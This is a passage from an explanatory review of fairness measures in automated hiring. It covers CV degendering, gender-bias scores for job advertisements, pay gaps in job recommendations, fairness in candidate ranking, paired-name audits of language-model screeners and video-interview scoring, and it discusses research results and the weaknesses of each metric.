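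Both measures can be calculated before anyone builds the hiring model. Mutual information amplification (MIA) needs the model's decisions, because it compares how much they reveal about the sensitive attribute with how much the records reveal:

MIA = MI(ŷ, s) − MI(y, s).

MI is mutual information, which the accuracy measure MID also uses. In the pool, the decisions carry 0.014 bits of information about gender and the records carry 0.029. MIA is the difference, about −0.015, so the system has not amplified the link between gender and qualification.

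Fabris and colleagues list MIA as conditional on y, but it only subtracts a quantity calculated from y and never compares women and men with the same recorded qualification. Suppose the system selected all 300 qualified men, no qualified women and 120 of the unqualified women. The selection rates would then be 50 and 30 per cent, matching the base rates, and MIA would be zero. A measure that did condition on y would show a true positive rate of 100 per cent for men and zero for women.

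### Taking gender out of CVs

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested how far a developer can reduce sAUC, using 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms. Men and women often have different occupations, which makes gender easy to guess, so the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. They then gradually removed information from the resulting 348,000 CVs and measured how well two kinds of model could still guess the applicant's gender.

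| Information removed | Word-frequency model | Neural language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | |
| Names, email addresses and web links | 0.78 | |
| Also words such as "waitress" and "fraternity" | 0.75 | |
| Also hobbies | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Also the 5,000 most revealing features | | 0.76 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing features | | 0.64 |
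| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | | 0.54 |

Some of the clues that remained after the first three steps were obvious, such as "ballet" or Wellesley, a women's college. Others were stylistic: "collaboratively" and "diligently" pointed to a woman, while "personally" and "aggressively" pointed to a man. On identical text, the word-frequency model scored 0.75 and the language model 0.82, so sAUC depends on the classifier as well as the data. A company that tests its CVs with a weak classifier will get a reassuringly low score and may then use a stronger model to rank the candidates.

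The figures in the last four rows are probably too low for a similar reason. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the language model after each removal, and a model trained on the stripped CVs might have learned to use the remaining clues. A general-purpose method for removing gender from word vectors only reduced sAUC from 0.68 to 0.67 in a third, simpler model.

They also trained a screening model to predict which applicants the firms would call back. It performed as well as before until sAUC had fallen to about 0.7, but it was useless by the time gender was almost impossible to guess. Part of this loss could be harmless, because the model learned from past callbacks. If recruiters had favoured men, a model that could no longer copy this preference would match their decisions less well.

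### Is an unguessable gender the same as a fair procedure?

The sAUC does not reflect whether the information an employer uses is relevant to the job, although relevance mattered in the work on people's judgements. An employer that ranked applicants by the last digit of their phone number would have an sAUC of about 0.5, yet every applicant would have good reason to complain. A hospital that considered only nursing experience would have a high sAUC, because more women than men have worked as nurses, but few people would call its procedure unfair for that reason. The measure also leaves out most of Leventhal's components, including the chance to correct a mistake.

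The measure also ignores how the hiring model uses the features. Two employers with the same CVs have the same sAUC, even if one employer's model relies on the revealing words and the other's gives them no weight. Fabris and colleagues say more work is needed on how to quantify process fairness in hiring, if it can suitably be quantified at all.

Defenders can reply that sAUC covers one component, the suppression of bias, and does so early and cheaply. Parasurama and Sedoc argue that a screening model becomes biased only if its training data are biased and it can also tell the groups apart. Removing a name or a link to a personal profile takes away some of that ability at little cost to the employer. This is a good case for using sAUC to look for proxies, but a weak one for treating a low value as proof of a fair procedure. (Whether removing proxies also makes selection rates more equal is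 a separate matter, which researchers have tested on video interviews.)

GTR and MIA have the opposite weakness because both depend on the records. MIA allows as much association with gender as the records contain, so a model that exactly reproduced biased ratings would pass. GTR can reveal biased ratings, but not if the regression includes a feature that was the means of discrimination.

### Scoring the wording of an advertisement

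The survey's representational measure scores the stereotypes in job descriptions. Psychologists distinguish agentic traits, such as ambition and assertiveness, from communal ones, such as warmth and consideration. Stereotypes associate the first kind with men and the second with women. The gender bias score (GBS) counts words of each kind. With x_m masculine words and x_f feminine words in an advertisement, it can be written as

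GBS = (x_m − x_f) / max(x_m, x_f).

The score runs from −1, where every gendered word is feminine, to 1, where every one is masculine. An invented advertisement might read: "We want an ambitious, competitive engineer with leadership experience and an adventurous outlook to support a growing team." It has four masculine words (ambitious, competitive, leadership and adventurous) and one feminine word (support), so its GBS is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Adding "considerate" and "interpersonal" would raise the feminine count to three and lower the score to 0.25.

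*Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation* (Hu, Alshehabi Al-Ani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this version of the score, recommends such additions because many masculine words have no neutral substitute. The method assumes that feminine words cancel out masculine ones. The formula also ignores text length, so a thousand-word advertisement with one "ambitious" and no feminine words scores 1, which is worse than the invented example. Hu and colleagues partly compensate by combining the count with a second score, which uses word vectors to estimate how close the whole text is to each list.

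Commercial tools that rate job advertisements depend on many such choices, so their results differ. Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, ran four tools from the German market on about 160,000 advertisements. The tools drew on much of the same psychological research but often disagreed about which texts might exclude women. Such software has to distinguish, for instance, "kind" meaning "caring" from "kind" meaning "type". No one could say which tool was right, because researchers have not measured how any collection of advertisements affects real applicants.

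### Does wording change who applies?

The idea that masculine wording in job advertisements deters women comes mainly from *Evidence that gendered wording in job advertisements exists and sustains gender inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011). In the experiments, women found jobs less appealing when the advertisements contained more masculine than feminine words. The wording affected whether women felt they would belong, which explained the result better than doubts about their skills. Seong and Parker (2023) repeated the work in *Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups?* and found the same effect for start-ups but not for established firms.

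People who find a job less appealing in an experiment may still apply for it. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, studied real online postings, first by observation and then in a field experiment. According to ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, the observational study covered 296,000 American postings and 487,000 job seekers. Feminine wording had a negligible effect on women's or men's interest in applying, and Castilla and Rho conclude that changing the wording does little for gender equality.

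*Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity* (2025), a large later project, reports contrary results from four field and laboratory studies with 37,920 participants in total. Replacing masculine words with neutral synonyms increased applications from women, and also from men who identify less with traditional masculinity. If so, comparing women with men misses part of the effect. In *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, a commentary on the project, Cheryan and Muragishi (2025) add that the effects may also differ among women, for example by race.

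Two field experiments on grammatical gender help explain why the results vary. In Spanish, a vacancy for an engineer traditionally uses the masculine "ingeniero". In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) worked with a Latin American technology job board that randomly assigned half of its 2,535 new advertisements to use neutral forms such as "ingeniera/o". On average, the change did not affect women's share of applicants. But where only about a fifth of similar advertisements posted at the same time had been changed, the neutral form raised women's share by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 14.6 per cent.

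Del Carpio and Fujiwara think that women read the neutral form as a sign of a welcoming employer, and that it loses this meaning once every employer uses it. A company could therefore benefit from changing its wording, but a law requiring every company to do so might achieve little, at least in the short run.

Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, found a similarly uneven pattern in 1,898 German advertisements. Changing a title such as "Entwickler" (developer) to "Entwickler:in" raised the number of female applicants by about half in business and management, without deterring men. It had no comparable effect in marketing, in IT overall, or in the three fields combined. They suggest that the change matters most where women's beliefs about a workplace are neither very pessimistic nor already favourable. They planned to estimate each field separately but did not predict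 which would respond, so this explanation needs a new test.

Neither experiment tested the trait words that GBS counts. The evidence suggests that wording sometimes affects who applies, but that no one can predict from a score of 0.75 how many women an advertisement will deter. An employer could find out by varying the wording at random and counting the applicants.

A critic could therefore object that the measure targets vocabulary while the real barriers lie elsewhere. One reply is that a stereotyped advertisement is objectionable even if it deters nobody, because it presents the job as meant for men. Another is that software now reads advertisements too, and a word such as "competitive" may affect how it matches women to vacancies even if the women themselves ignore it. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), language models acted as recruiters and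 rated how well a job suited a candidate. Agentic wording in the advertisement put female candidates at a disadvantage, and the effect was significant for three of the models individually. The effect was negligible when the models answered as job seekers.

### The pay attached to a recommendation

The survey's only impact measure, salary difference (SD), applies to a system that matches each candidate to a vacancy:

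SD = mean of W(f(x)) in group g − mean of W(f(x)) outside group g,

where f(x) is the vacancy matched to a candidate with features x, and W is the average wage for that kind of job. A negative value for women means that the system points them towards lower-paid work.

In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) studied a Dutch recruitment business with 12 million vacancy texts and about 900,000 usable CVs. They inferred gender from first names and then worked with anonymised texts. They used a standard method to turn each text into a list of 300 numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers. They then matched each of 10,000 CVs to the closest of 23,501 vacancies that stated a salary.

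They compared the original numbers with two attempts to remove gender. The simpler one replaced words such as "she" and "man" with neutral ones. The other, adversarial training, used three neural networks. The first rewrote the numbers, the second used the result to predict which industries the person was interested in, and the third used it to predict the person's gender. Training adjusted the first network to make the second's predictions more accurate and the third's less accurate.

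| Version of the texts | Women's matches, per hour | Men's matches, per hour | Estimated annual gap | AUC for guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €25.28 | €26.09 | €1,680 | 0.94 |
| Neutral words | €25.19 | €26.14 | €1,900 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial | €27.06 | €27.15 | €180 | 0.82 |

Adversarial training reduced the pay gap by 89 per cent, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. A classifier could still guess gender well, so the system was far from fair by process measures even though its average impact was nearly equal. Replacing gendered words made gender slightly harder to guess but widened the pay gap. A company that monitored only sAUC, which measures how well gender can be guessed, would have missed both changes in the pay gap.

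The average also hides a wider gap at the median and large differences between fields. After adversarial training, the gap between the median woman's match and the median man's rose from 22 to 33 cents an hour. Women interested in accounting still got matches that paid €1.42 an hour less than men's, down from €3.64. Women interested in automation and internet jobs went from 24 cents behind men to €1.50 ahead. In education and research, women went from €1.39 ahead to €1.41 behind.

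Fabris and colleagues list SD as unconditional in their table, but they define it as a comparison of women and men in the same industry. Industry here means the fields in which a job seeker has expressed interest, so it is one of the features x, and holding it constant is a form of conditioning. Only the pooled figures of €1,680 and €180 are unconditional. Whether to use the pooled or the within-industry figures depends, as with the two jobs in the earlier example, on whether people chose their industry freely.

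The main objection to SD is that it uses the salaries of recommended jobs, which people may never earn. A system could close the gap by matching women to well-paid jobs that they have no chance of getting. Rus and colleagues had no data on whether the matches were good, and there are signs that quality suffered. When they used the adversarial numbers to predict people's industries of interest, the share of true interests that the classifier found fell from 37 to 21 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it can stay high even when the classifier misses many interests, because most people are interested in only a few of the 21 industries.

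Supporters can answer that people seldom apply for jobs they never hear about, so a gap in recommended pay is worth knowing even if it doesn't show what happens later. Reporting match quality alongside SD would address the problem of poor matches. That requires data on what happened after the recommendation, which is the main reason impact measures are rare. An auditor would need to know which recommended jobs people applied for, who received an offer and at what pay, and ideally what they would have earned without the system. The job site usually holds the application data, and employers hold the rest.

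*Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2025) links the wording of nearly 158,000 Indian job advertisements to 6.45 million applications. Jobs whose wording favoured women, openly or by implication, paid less but attracted more female applicants. Gendered language accounted for up to 17 per cent of the gap between the wages of the jobs that women and men applied for. The study covers only the wages offered, and part of the pattern may arise because low-paying employers write different advertisements.

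Pay is also only one of the things a job provides. Women tend to search closer to home, so a system that sent them to better-paid but distant vacancies would improve SD but might leave some of them worse off. An impact measure that included commuting time or working hours would have to account for how candidates weigh these against pay, and women and men may weigh them differently for reasons that are themselves unfair.

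## CV ranking: who counts as qualified

A recruiter who searches a CV database sees a ranked list and rarely reads to the end, so auditors look at who appears near the top. To judge whether too few women appear there, they need a reference population, such as everyone in the database, everyone who applied or only the people qualified for the job. Depending on which population they choose, the same list can look badly skewed or almost perfectly fair.

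### The target share

Skew at k (skew@k) compares a group's share of the first k places with a target:

skew@k = ln[(N_g / k) / D_g],

where N_g is the number of people from group g in those places and D_g is the share the auditor thinks the group should have. Zero means that the group has exactly its target share, and a negative value means that it has less.

Suppose a system ranks the 1,000 applicants in the example pool and puts 28 women in the top 100. Women are 40 per cent of all applicants. With that share as the target, skew is ln(0.28 / 0.40) = −0.36, which means that women have 70 per cent of the places they would get under the target. Women are 29 per cent of the applicants recorded as qualified (120 of 420), and with that target skew is −0.02, or 98 per cent of the target places. An auditor who thought that half of the list should be women would get a skew of −0.58, or 56 per cent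 of the target places.

Fabris and colleagues classify skew@k as unconditional in their survey, and its formula contains neither y nor x, but both can enter through the target, D_g. If D_g is women's share of the qualified applicants, the measure does not count any gap that recorded qualifications explain. If D_g is women's share of the applicants with a driving licence, the measure conditions on the licence. A skew near zero could therefore mean quite different things at two companies that use different targets.

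Even with a target based on y, skew@k is weaker than a comparison of true positive rates, because it counts the women in the top 100 whether or not they are qualified. All 28 could be unqualified and skew@k would still be −0.02.

Normalised discounted cumulative KL divergence (NDKL) extends the comparison to every rank and to any number of groups. At each rank k, the auditor multiplies each group's actual share of the places so far by its skew and adds up the results. This gives the KL divergence d_k between the actual and the desired shares. NDKL is a weighted average,

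NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ d_k / log₂(k + 1),

where Z is the sum of the weights 1 / log₂(k + 1), the same ones that DRD uses.

For a list of two men followed by two women and a target of one half, the divergences for the top one, two, three and four candidates are 0.69, 0.69, 0.06 and 0, and NDKL is 0.45. Putting the two women first also gives 0.45, so NDKL does not show which group is ahead. A list that alternates man, woman, man, woman still scores 0.28, because the first position can hold only one person. NDKL is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a ranking than for judging a single ranking, and it depends on the target just as skew does.

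### When the groups are equally qualified

It would not matter whether a fairness measure covered all applicants or only qualified ones if the same share of every group were qualified. This is rarely true of real applicant pools, but researchers can build a pool where it is. FairCVdb, a dataset used in the FairCVs line of research, contains 24,000 synthetic profiles. Each has a score calculated from the candidate's sector and from competencies such as education, experience and languages, without regard to gender. The dataset also has a second set of scores that includes a penalty for women, as a biased assessor's scores might.

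Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, trained CV-scoring models on each set and used each model to shortlist 500 candidates. They treated the unbiased scores as the truth, so "qualified" here means having one of the 500 highest unbiased scores. The results below are for models built on BERT, an early language model.

| Training scores | Women's share of shortlist | Women's share divided by men's, or the reverse if lower | TPR, men | TPR, women |
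|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 51.4% | 0.95 | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Biased | 30.6% | 0.44 | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| Biased, gendered words removed | 49.2% | 0.97 | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Biased, adversarial training | 45.8% | 0.85 | 86.4% | 79.6% |

The model trained on biased scores shows gaps between groups in both selection rates and true positive rates, and the two repairs largely remove them. Because the groups have equal base rates, a difference in qualifications cannot justify a gap in selection rates. Peña and colleagues cite the equal base rates as their reason for applying the four-fifths threshold to the data.

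The measures still differ in size. Under the biased scores, women's selection rate was 44 per cent of men's and their true positive rate was 63 per cent. These percentages imply that the shortlist contained 128 unqualified men and 16 unqualified women. Equal opportunity does not count those 144 people, although each took a place from someone better qualified.

### LinkedIn's target and log-rank regression

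*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik et al., 2019) describes how LinkedIn re-ranked the results of Talent Search, its tool for recruiters. The candidate pool had not been balanced by gender, so LinkedIn had to choose a target mix for each query. It treated the members who matched a recruiter's search criteria as qualified and used their gender mix as the target. If 20 per cent of the matches were women, the algorithm aimed for 20 per cent women at every cut-off in the ranking, and otherwise followed the original scores.

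In a live test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, which is unsurprising because the algorithm enforced the same target that defined "representative". The test was more informative about business metrics, which showed no statistically significant change, so the company deployed the method to all users of its recruiter product. The company's 2023 policy instead makes calibrated scores the default.

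A query-specific target controls for whatever the recruiter searches for. If a recruiter requires ten years of unbroken employment, this removes many mothers from both the results and the target, so the ranking can still meet the target. The target also treats everyone who matches the query as equally qualified, even if some have far more relevant experience.

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) later examined the same product in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected results for a wide range of occupations, inferred people's gender and race, and reported under-representation. One of their two measures was MinSkew@k, the skew of the group furthest below its target.

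Log-rank regression (LRR) handles qualifications differently. Instead of setting a target, the auditor fits the model

ln(rank) = β_x x + β_s s + μ + ε,

where ε is the part of the ranking that the model cannot explain. As in ground-truth regression, the result is β_s, the weight on the sensitive attribute. If s = 1 for women, a weight of 0.05 means that a woman appears about 5 per cent further down the list than a man with the same features, at place 21 instead of 20 or 105 instead of 100.

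Chen and colleagues used the method in 2018 on about 855,000 candidates from the CV search engines of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. After controlling for the features that a recruiter could see, including education and skills, they found a small disadvantage for women. A legitimate feature hidden from outsiders might explain it.

The two approaches can give different results for the same list. If the women who match a search have less experience than the men, and the engine ranks by experience, women are under-represented at the top relative to LinkedIn's target. But β_s is zero in the regression, because experience accounts for their lower places.

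### Recruiters and a recommender at Jobindex

Both studies concern what recruiters see. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) follows the process as far as the decision to contact a candidate. The study took place at the Danish agency where Kaya and Bogers had earlier interviewed people about fairness. Since 2023, recruiters there have been able to review or skip the recommender's list of 100 candidates before searching the CV database themselves. The search results hide names, photographs, ages and gender.

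The data cover 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025 and about 1.35 million contacts with candidates. Recruiters consulted the recommendations for 37,070 jobs and skipped them for 21,695. For each month, Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so a value of 1 means equal rates. They counted a candidate as selected if the system recommended them or if a recruiter viewed, clicked on or contacted them. The "top of the list" is the first n recommendations for a job, where n is the number of people the recruiter contacted for it. This imitates a system that contacts candidates without human involvement.

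| | Recruiter alone | AI alone | Recruiter with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended (100 candidates) | | 0.642 | 0.659 |
| Top of the list | | 0.699 | 0.710 |
| Viewed | 0.687 | | 0.734 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | | 0.854 |

The recommender alone produced the least equal results, possibly because it was trained on data from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Recruiters working alone did better, and those who consulted the recommender's list did best. For this last group, the ratio was 0.791 for people they contacted from the list and 0.876 for people they later found through their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the recommender do better together than separately, and that closer scrutiny of candidates leads to fairer choices.

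The study design cannot show that consulting the AI caused the difference, because recruiters chose which jobs to use it for, partly based on the sector and how hard the job seemed. The recommender worked the same way for every job, yet the table shows that its lists had a ratio of 0.659 for the jobs where recruiters consulted it and 0.642 for all jobs. This implies a ratio of roughly 0.61 for the jobs where they didn't, though the estimate is approximate because the figures are averages of monthly ratios. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.05 before any recruiter acted, slightly more than the 0.04 difference between the two groups of contacted candidates.

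The comparison within the consulted jobs avoids this problem but has another. A recruiter who has already contacted the suitable men on a male-dominated list may find more women among the remaining candidates without having learned anything from the list.

Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic parity (CDP), meaning equal selection rates among comparable candidates. But their main results use every CV online that month as the reference population, which by their own definitions makes CDP identical to ordinary demographic parity. The figure of 0.813 compares all women in the database with all men, so a gap could arise even if recruiters treated women and men the same within each trade, as in the two-job example.

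A further analysis conditions on job category, comparing women and men whose CVs fall in the same category. The gap persists, with women contacted at a higher rate than men in only 13 of the 87 categories. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.59 among electricians, 81 per cent of whom are men. It was also below 1 among nurses and midwives (0.87) and in childcare (0.73), although most of the CVs in both categories belong to women. The exceptions include medical secretaries (2.43) and executive management (1.39), although three-quarters of the CVs in executive management belong to men.

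Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be compensating for gender imbalances in occupations. This would fit the figures for nursing and childcare but not those for electricians, where compensation should have favoured women. The occupational categories are also broad, and an automatic classifier assigned them to the CVs, so differences in specialism or experience could explain part of the remaining gap. Kaya and Bogers leave an analysis based on actual qualifications to future work.

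More equal lists had no visible downside, and jobs with a higher ratio had very slightly more positive replies from candidates (a correlation of 0.067). Jobindex rarely learns whom the employer hired, so the study could not measure whether the extra women contacted got jobs.

### Do balanced lists lead to balanced choices?

At Jobindex, recruiters made a male-dominated list more equal. Fair-ranking methods instead rely on a balanced list leading people to choose more equally. Peng and colleagues tested this in 2019 by giving people gender-balanced slates of candidates and asking whom they would recommend. Balancing the slate reduced the gender gap in some occupations, but in others people's preference for one gender was strong enough to persist.

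*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2021) reached a similar conclusion by simulating hiring decisions with data from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers. Rankings that gave under-represented candidates more exposure generally raised their selection rates, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles. A skew of zero in the search results is therefore weak evidence about who gets hired, and an employer that adopts such a ranking should also measure selection rates at the next stage.

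### Language models and paired CVs

Many employers now give CVs to a general-purpose language model. Auditors seldom have access to the applicants or the decisions, so they borrow a method from field experiments on discrimination. They write a CV, change only the name or another sign of race or gender in a copy, and compare the model's responses to the two. Qualifications are equal within each pair by design, so the auditor needs no record y and no list of legitimate features.

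This is the extreme case of conditioning on all of x. A language model that reads the name can still fail the test, which measures how much the name itself matters.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The audit used about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of made-up candidates for each. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview. The racial gap is the percentage of white-named candidates who got a "yes" minus the percentage of black-named candidates who did.

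Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose just the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and just the black-named one in 443. Over 24,024 pairs, that is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The gap was 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment with large American employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured black names at the 1 per cent significance level, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points. Two more showed smaller gaps in the same direction that were not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the other four showed no significant gap. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant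 gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it, and the earlier results come from a single model. The evidence that recent models do not favour white names in this task is much stronger than the evidence about how models in general behaved in 2023.

Other audits found partly similar results. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made models choose between equally qualified candidates and found that they generally chose white men least often. The pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. *AgentFairBench* found only one large gap, which favoured names typical of black women.

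A different type of system gave the opposite result. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2024 study of three models that rank CVs by how well the text matches a job description. In the 2024 study, white names ranked significantly higher in 85 per cent of tests and black names in 9 per cent. One model's disparate impact ratio (DI) for white and black men in the top 50 places averaged 0.76, but ranged from 0.04 to 1 across individual rankings.

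The share of rankings that count as discriminatory depends on the threshold. It is 55 per cent with the four-fifths threshold and 21 per cent with a threshold of 0.67, which corresponds to the smallest statistically significant split of 50 places (30 to 20). Wilson and colleagues also reviewed the studies behind the 21 measures in the hiring survey and found that 21 of 28 sets of results included no estimate of variability.

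### Stability and validity

Variability matters especially for language models because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score the same 572 real CVs in 11 occupations seven times. On average, a single run left out 30 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's usual top five and 18 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

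They then added a line stating a candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, or a name that suggested one. This pushed 25 to 50 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's top five off the shortlist, and 4 to 15 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's. The demographic details had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or ranks. An auditor who ran each version only once could easily have mistaken the instability for discrimination.

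The audit also covered JEV, a model that picks from fixed answers instead of generating text. JEV was far more stable, so even tiny effects were detectable, such as CVs with Black names scoring 0.24 points higher out of 100 than those with white names. The lack of significant effects in the other two models may therefore reflect noise as much as fairness. With 572 CVs, the study could miss gaps as small as those Gao and colleagues measured over 24,024 pairs.

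A model that picked candidates at random would also treat names equally, so Castleman and colleagues tested whether models could identify the better candidate. They created pairs in which one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other. With a difference of three, most models chose the better candidate more than 95 per cent of the time. With a difference of one, GPT-5 was right in 83 to 90 per cent of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44 to 50 per cent. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a person then reviews the case.

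These are favourable conditions, since one candidate had everything the other had and more. On real pairs of CVs and job descriptions that carried a label for fit, the two GPT-6 models in the audit by Ul Haq and colleagues ranked a fitting candidate above an unfitting one only about 64 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. (The labels may themselves contain errors.)

Wording also causes unequal treatment that changing the name on a CV cannot detect. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote CVs for 102 invented candidates without altering their qualifications, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs or polishing the prose. In small open models, this changed 28 to 46 per cent of the decisions about which of two candidates was better, though some of the new decisions corrected earlier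 mistakes.

The attempts to remove gender from CVs showed that women and men tend to describe their work in different words. A model that reacts to style could therefore favour one group, and a paired audit that gives both candidates the same text would not detect it.

### From pairs to applicant pools

For the same reason, a paired audit cannot provide selection rates for real applicants. It assigns every CV to both groups, which removes group differences in education, career breaks, writing style and the jobs people apply for. In a real applicant pool, all of these affect who gets an interview. Ul Haq and colleagues state that their experiments measure how models respond to controlled changes, not the disparate impact on real applicants.

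In the example pool, a paired audit and DI can give opposite results. Suppose the system also reads names, and a woman's name adds 2 percentage points to the chance of selection. A paired audit would show a bias in favour of women. But the women's selection rate would rise only from 31 to 33 per cent, against 45 per cent for men, so DI would be 0.73, still below the four-fifths threshold.

Only records of actual applicants and decisions can provide that second figure, and the employer or its software supplier usually holds them. Rejected applicants may have to sue to see them, as in the class action against the software company Workday. Even with these records, a DI of 0.73 does not show that the system gives women's names a small advantage.

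## Video-interview scoring: do the flavours agree?

A paired audit changes only the name on a CV. This is hard to do with a recorded interview, because face, voice and choice of words can all reveal the speaker's group. Researchers have instead trained scoring systems on collections of recordings and applied several fairness measures to each. Their results test the common beliefs that an accurate system treats groups fairly and that removing proxies makes selection rates more equal. Most of these systems date from 2021 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how the measures relate to each other than of how current products perform.

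### From a recording to a score

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, a survey by Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), cites a 2022 poll in which up to 86 per cent of employers said they used technology-driven interviews. Software that scores these interviews usually draws on three kinds of signal: verbal (the words and phrases a candidate uses), paraverbal (the sound of the voice, such as its loudness and steadiness) and visual (the face and body).

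Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, built a system of this kind. Software estimated facial muscle movements in each video frame, then summarised them with a few statistics such as the median and range. It processed the voice similarly and counted words and phrases across all of a candidate's answers. This produced about 5,650 verbal, 125 paraverbal and 250 visual features per candidate. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learned which combinations of features went with high ratings.

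The 733 participants, mostly students in the later years of a degree, recorded answers to six questions for an imaginary job as a team leader. No participant actually did the job. After an hour or two of training, at least three research assistants watched each interview and rated how far they agreed that the person should be hired and would perform well. The average of their ratings is y, so the model learned to predict the assistants' opinions.

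Other research uses the 10,000 YouTube clips that paid online workers rated. ChaLearn, a non-profit organisation that runs data science competitions, cut these 15-second clips from more than 3,000 videos, many of them beauty tips or question-and-answer sessions. The workers were told only to imagine they were human resources specialists choosing people to interview. Even so, researchers who looked into 29 vendors of automated video assessment found one that had used the clips for the initial training of its model.

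### Accurate predictions, unequal selection

The same researchers rebuilt two of the best entries in ChaLearn's competition and checked them with several fairness measures. Both models were very accurate by the competition's standard, the mean squared error between predicted and actual ratings, and that error was similar for women and men. But the raters had slightly preferred women, and both models increased that preference. Men's disparate impact ratio (DI) passed the four-fifths test in the actual ratings but failed it more than once in the models' output. One model's DI was also below 0.8 for African American speakers.

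Like DI, the false negative rate ratio (FNRR) showed a disadvantage for men. It was highest for men, so the models were especially likely to reject men whom the raters would have invited. A difference in base rates therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Of the accuracy measures, the balanced classification rate and mutual information showed differences between groups that the squared error did not, and the balanced classification rate was the more sensitive of the two.

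One possible cause is that the models' scores varied less than the ratings did. Predictions that stay close to the average keep errors small but can widen the gap in pass rates between groups. Suppose ratings average 0.52 for women and 0.48 for men, and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.50, 55.3 per cent of women and 44.7 per cent of men pass, a DI of 0.81. If a model's scores have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.10, 57.9 per cent of women and 42.1 per cent of men pass, a DI of 0.73. The model's errors can be equally large for both sexes and average zero for each, in which case the absolute-error difference and the mean error difference (MED) would both be zero.

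Both models gave Asian speakers lower scores than white speakers, although the raters had been more willing to invite the Asian speakers. An employer who checked the ratings for bias would have expected the models to favour Asian speakers. The researchers think the predictions were unreliable because the clips contained few Asian speakers, but they could not rule out an accident of the sample.

Singhania and colleagues compared both signed and absolute errors between groups. They also took more care over the data, collecting videos from several countries and using raters from several racial backgrounds. They built two models of social skills, one using features that experts chose because they could plausibly cause a good impression, and the other using deep learning to find patterns automatically. After comparing the models' errors by race and gender, and testing how well the scores predicted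 interview outcomes, they concluded that the evidence strongly supports the use of AI to score video interviews. Their results are a reasonable defence against the charge that a tool works for only one group. But as the bell curves show, selection rates can differ even when both kinds of error are equal, so an employer would still have to calculate those rates at its own cut-off.

To prevent differences in the ratings from causing a gap, Booth and colleagues dropped 203 women from the sample, which left 262 women and 262 men with almost identical average ratings. Selecting the top tenth by the assistants' ratings gave a DI of 1. They measured a model's accuracy by how closely its ranking of candidates matched the assistants', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

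A model that used only words had an accuracy of 0.45 and an average DI of 0.87. Adding the voice and the face raised accuracy only to 0.46 and cut average DI to 0.76. The combined model failed the four-fifths test in 73 of 100 repetitions with different random splits of the data. The model that used only the face and body had both the lowest accuracy, 0.16, and the lowest average DI, 0.52, so lower accuracy did not always come with a higher DI.

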